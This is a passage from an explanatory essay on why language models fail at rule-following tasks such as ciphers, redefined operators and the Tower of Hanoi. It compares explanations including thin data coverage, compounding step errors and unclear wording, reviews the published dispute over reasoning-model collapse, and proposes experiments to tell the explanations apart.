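Thin data coverage is a different explanation from a bias toward probable answers, though the two are easy to confuse. It predicts errors on rare tasks even when the answers are equally probable. GPT-4 correctly decoded a message as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the cipher shifted each letter by 13 places, but with a shift of 12, it wrote "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The right answer was the same both times, but a shift of 13 is over 100 times more common on the internet. In the reversal task, only the probability of the answer changes, so a shortage of reversal examples can't explain the gap between 97% and 53%.

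o1-preview responded differently to the two. It scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, a much rarer task. Scores that close to 100% can hide a difference, so McCoy, Yao and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order substantially better than into reverse order. Even so, it was much less sensitive to the rarity of a task than earlier models, while its sensitivity to probable answers remained clear.

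Coverage probably matters for redefinition, since the experiments with Markov chains showed that a network may infer a rule only when its training sources are varied enough. But coverage alone doesn't explain why most of the models did worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols, since neither altered version of C* is likely to have appeared in any model's training data.

An unclear instruction can also make a model seem to have failed to apply a rule. If the wording is at fault, clearer wording should remove the errors, and people given the original wording should also disagree about the answer. Unclear wording plausibly explains why models kept the Earth's usual surface area after a change to π, and why they left donated loaves out of a sum. It can't explain the errors in C*, because its rules have only one reading.

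### Errors that add up

A model may know a rule and still slip. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 99.5% per step:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.90

0.995¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.39

A test with 20-step problems would suggest that the model has the rule, and one with 190-step problems that it mostly doesn't, although the model does exactly the same thing at every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which the success rate falls to s:

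H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising the step accuracy p from 99.5% to 99.9% increases H, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% success rate, from about 138 to about 693. Few benchmarks would detect the change in accuracy that produces this fivefold increase.

One experiment tested execution alone by giving models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3 32B, the best of the first group, got fewer than half of its runs completely right by turn 15. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the smaller ones could already do a single step.

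The error rate also rose as the task went on, so pᵗ, which assumes a constant error rate, is too simple. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier turns to contain a chosen share of mistakes. With no mistakes, accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat below its starting level, and it fell further as they added mistakes. They suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a record full of errors with more errors. If so, the explanations based on compounding errors and next-token training partly overlap. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models trained to think before answering.

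Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also reject a constant error rate. On their account, small inaccuracies in attention accumulate over the context, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2, it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

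where c is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant error rate, with r chosen so that the two agree at 190 steps.

| Steps | Constant error of 0.5% per step | Accumulating noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 100% |
| 60 | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 61% | 83% |
| 190 | 39% | 39% |

The second column of percentages stays flat and then drops. *BeyondBench* (2025) interprets such drops as a sign that models lack systematic ways to keep track of a problem. Most open-source models in that benchmark solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, with three to five disks and failed completely with six or more. Accumulating noise can also produce a steep drop, so steepness alone doesn't show that a model lacks a rule for larger problems.

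Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts, and it usually fitted well. This only modestly supports the proposed mechanism, because the formula has two adjustable parameters and a version with a different growth rate fitted comparably well. The formula's one complete failure, on Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in ordinary addition, is more informative. Those errors followed no smooth curve, perhaps because the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt forced the model to work through lists of digits and avoided the word "addition". Errors may therefore follow a smooth curve when a model makes slips in a single procedure, and an erratic one when it uses several heuristics.

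### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The hardest case to classify comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper in which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be enlarged without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 and 10 need 1,023. Accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight disks, and near that point the models began to write less as the puzzles grew. Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

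Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the puzzles measured something other than reasoning ability. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under safety rules. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original study counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that models deliberately cut long lists of moves short. Several models did very well when asked for a program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm conclusions. Writing that program is a standard textbook exercise, so it may only require recall.

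Output limits explain little of the collapse. By Lawsen's own corrected estimate, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the unsolvable crossings and pointed out that with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move at about move 40. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) retested puzzles of up to eight disks with a 30,000-token budget, and no model ran out of tokens.

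An early mistake does not rule out compounding, however. If half of all attempts go wrong within 40 moves, step accuracy is about 98.3%, and the chance of finishing 255 moves is

0.5^(255/40) ≈ 1%

which is close to the collapse that Apple's researchers saw. Supplying the algorithm would not help much either, because it removes the need to find a plan but not the 255 chances to slip. Raju and Netrapalli found the same fall with relabelled disks and the algorithm in the prompt, and their formula fitted it.

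Two observations count against this reading. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, so the risk of error per move was not constant, although more disks may make each move harder to track. The same model could solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Compounding can't explain that difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river-crossing puzzles may be scarce in the training data.

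Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even when they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, the model failed from about eight disks. This method avoids one long answer, but the full solution still needs as many correct moves. On solvable crossings, the model managed even 100 pairs with a boat for four. That takes about 200 moves, but they repeat one pattern: two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back. The model did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Scarce data is unlikely to fully explain the failures, since puzzles with 100 pairs must also be rare in text.

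The dispute therefore mixed at least three things: a few impossible questions, slips in a known procedure, and real difficulty in finding a plan. *LEAD* (2026) is better designed to separate them. It supplies the strategy and has the model write each move with the resulting position, which distinguishes a wrong choice of move from a wrong update. In one condition, the model sees only the current position, without the record of earlier steps, and writes one move and the position from which the next step starts. A wrong position still carries over.

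### What written steps can show

If a model fails when it must answer at once but succeeds when it writes out the steps, it probably had the rule but could not apply it in one pass. Sinha and colleagues report that, without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions in a single turn, while R1, the version trained to reason, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. Writing out the steps may not explain the whole difference between V3 and R1, because R1's extra training may have taught it the procedure.

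Written steps can also cause failure, so the inference doesn't work in the other direction. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) fine-tuned models on logic problems either to answer directly or to write a proof first, then tested them on longer problems. Written proofs helped on broad, shallow tasks, which have many different problems with few steps each, and hurt on narrow, deep ones, which have fewer problems with many steps each. In a summary for the Kempner Institute, William Tong and Ege Çakar report that direct answers had an advantage of up to 50 percentage points on deep tasks, and suggest that long proofs dilute the information the model needs. The models learned from fixed, correct proofs, so the result may not apply to systems that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning.

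On C* programs, writing out the steps greatly raised GPT-4o-mini's score with the standard rules and with unfamiliar symbols, but not with swapped operators. This helps separate two causes of failure when symbols are redefined. The written steps gave the model space it had lacked to work through the rules, but did not stop the operators' usual meanings from interfering.

### People and believable conclusions

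Content also affects how people apply logical rules. Many accept the argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, even though it doesn't follow from the premises. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared people and language models on three kinds of reasoning problem, including arguments like this one, and found that both did better when the content supported the logical inference.

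This similarity weakens the inference from "content affects the answers" to "the architecture cannot represent the rule", unless one also accepts that inference for people. It doesn't show a shared cause, because language models learn from text that people wrote and may have learned human errors from it. People in the Inverse Scaling contest also answered the simple redefinition questions correctly, so models resemble people more closely on invariants than on redefinition.

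### The best case for each position

Gary Marcus holds that networks need built-in symbols. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites the Apple results as support, along with a Tufts University study of models that control robots. In that study, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. It also solved an unseen four-block version 78% of the time, while the neural models failed. A planner that operates on variables works the same way whichever block fills them, as a structural rule requires. But as Marcus acknowledges, its designers built this system for the task. The result shows that a supplied rule generalises well, but not where a general system would get its rules.

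Tom McCoy and Paul Smolensky hold that symbolic structure emerges in ordinary networks as an approximation. DISCOVER found such structure in large models. A noisy copy of an exact procedure should behave much as Raju and Netrapalli describe, getting short problems right and long ones increasingly wrong. This is the most natural explanation for a model that follows a Tower of Hanoi algorithm for 100 moves and then makes a mistake. It explains Gemini's erratic addition less well, since there may have been no single procedure to approximate.

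Those who hold that data and scale suffice can point to how quickly failures have disappeared. o1-preview nearly closed the gap between common and rare tasks, larger models execute longer sequences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled swapped operators in short programs, all without built-in symbols. But not every weakness has shrunk with size. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models without thinking were no less prone to copy their own mistakes, whereas a change in training helped. "More data" is also a weak explanation unless its proponents specify which data, since no corpus can contain every possible redefinition.

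### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test redefinition, an evaluator could start by giving an existing model the earlier test that defines + as subtraction and, for comparison, the same test with an unfamiliar symbol. The prompt should state that the definition holds throughout, and people should answer the same questions to check that the wording is clear. If the model gets single calculations right and only long ones wrong, errors are accumulating across steps.

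Varying the size of the numbers can then test whether the model gives the old answer because that text is common in training data. For 7 + 3, the old answer, 10, follows the question many times in training data. For 7183 + 2946, the old answer, 10129, has probably never followed it. If the model gives the old answer much more often for small numbers, it is relying on a stored association. If it does so equally often for small and large numbers, it has tied the symbol to a procedure and is applying a rule, but the wrong one.

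Separating the effect of the architecture from the effects of the objective and the data requires training new networks. Researchers could train transformers and recurrent networks of similar ability on the same artificial text, and vary the share of passages that redefine a symbol. Half of the networks would learn to predict every token, and the other half would learn to predict only the answers. Researchers would then test all the networks on passages that redefine symbols that never changed meaning during training.

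The same design works for invariants, with passages that state one problem in several units or with several sets of names. The test would change the units of a quantity that always had the same unit in training. It should include objects with no usual size, so that what the model has learned about typical values can't influence its answer.

| Explanation | Result for redefinition | Result for invariants |
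|---|---|---|
| Architecture | One design does worse at every share of redefinitions | One design does worse however varied the units are |
| Next-token objective | Networks trained only on answers keep the old meaning less often | Networks trained only on answers drift less towards usual values |
| Thin coverage | Errors fall as other symbols change meaning more often | Errors fall as other quantities appear in more units |
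| Ambiguous instructions | Explicit wording removes the errors, and people err without it | The same |
| Compounding errors | Single steps are right and long sequences fail | Single conversions are right and long problems fail |

More than one row could be true, and different rows could be true for the two failures. The architecture would be the cause only if the first row still held after the networks had seen many varied examples, because a design that merely learns more slowly would also do worse at first.
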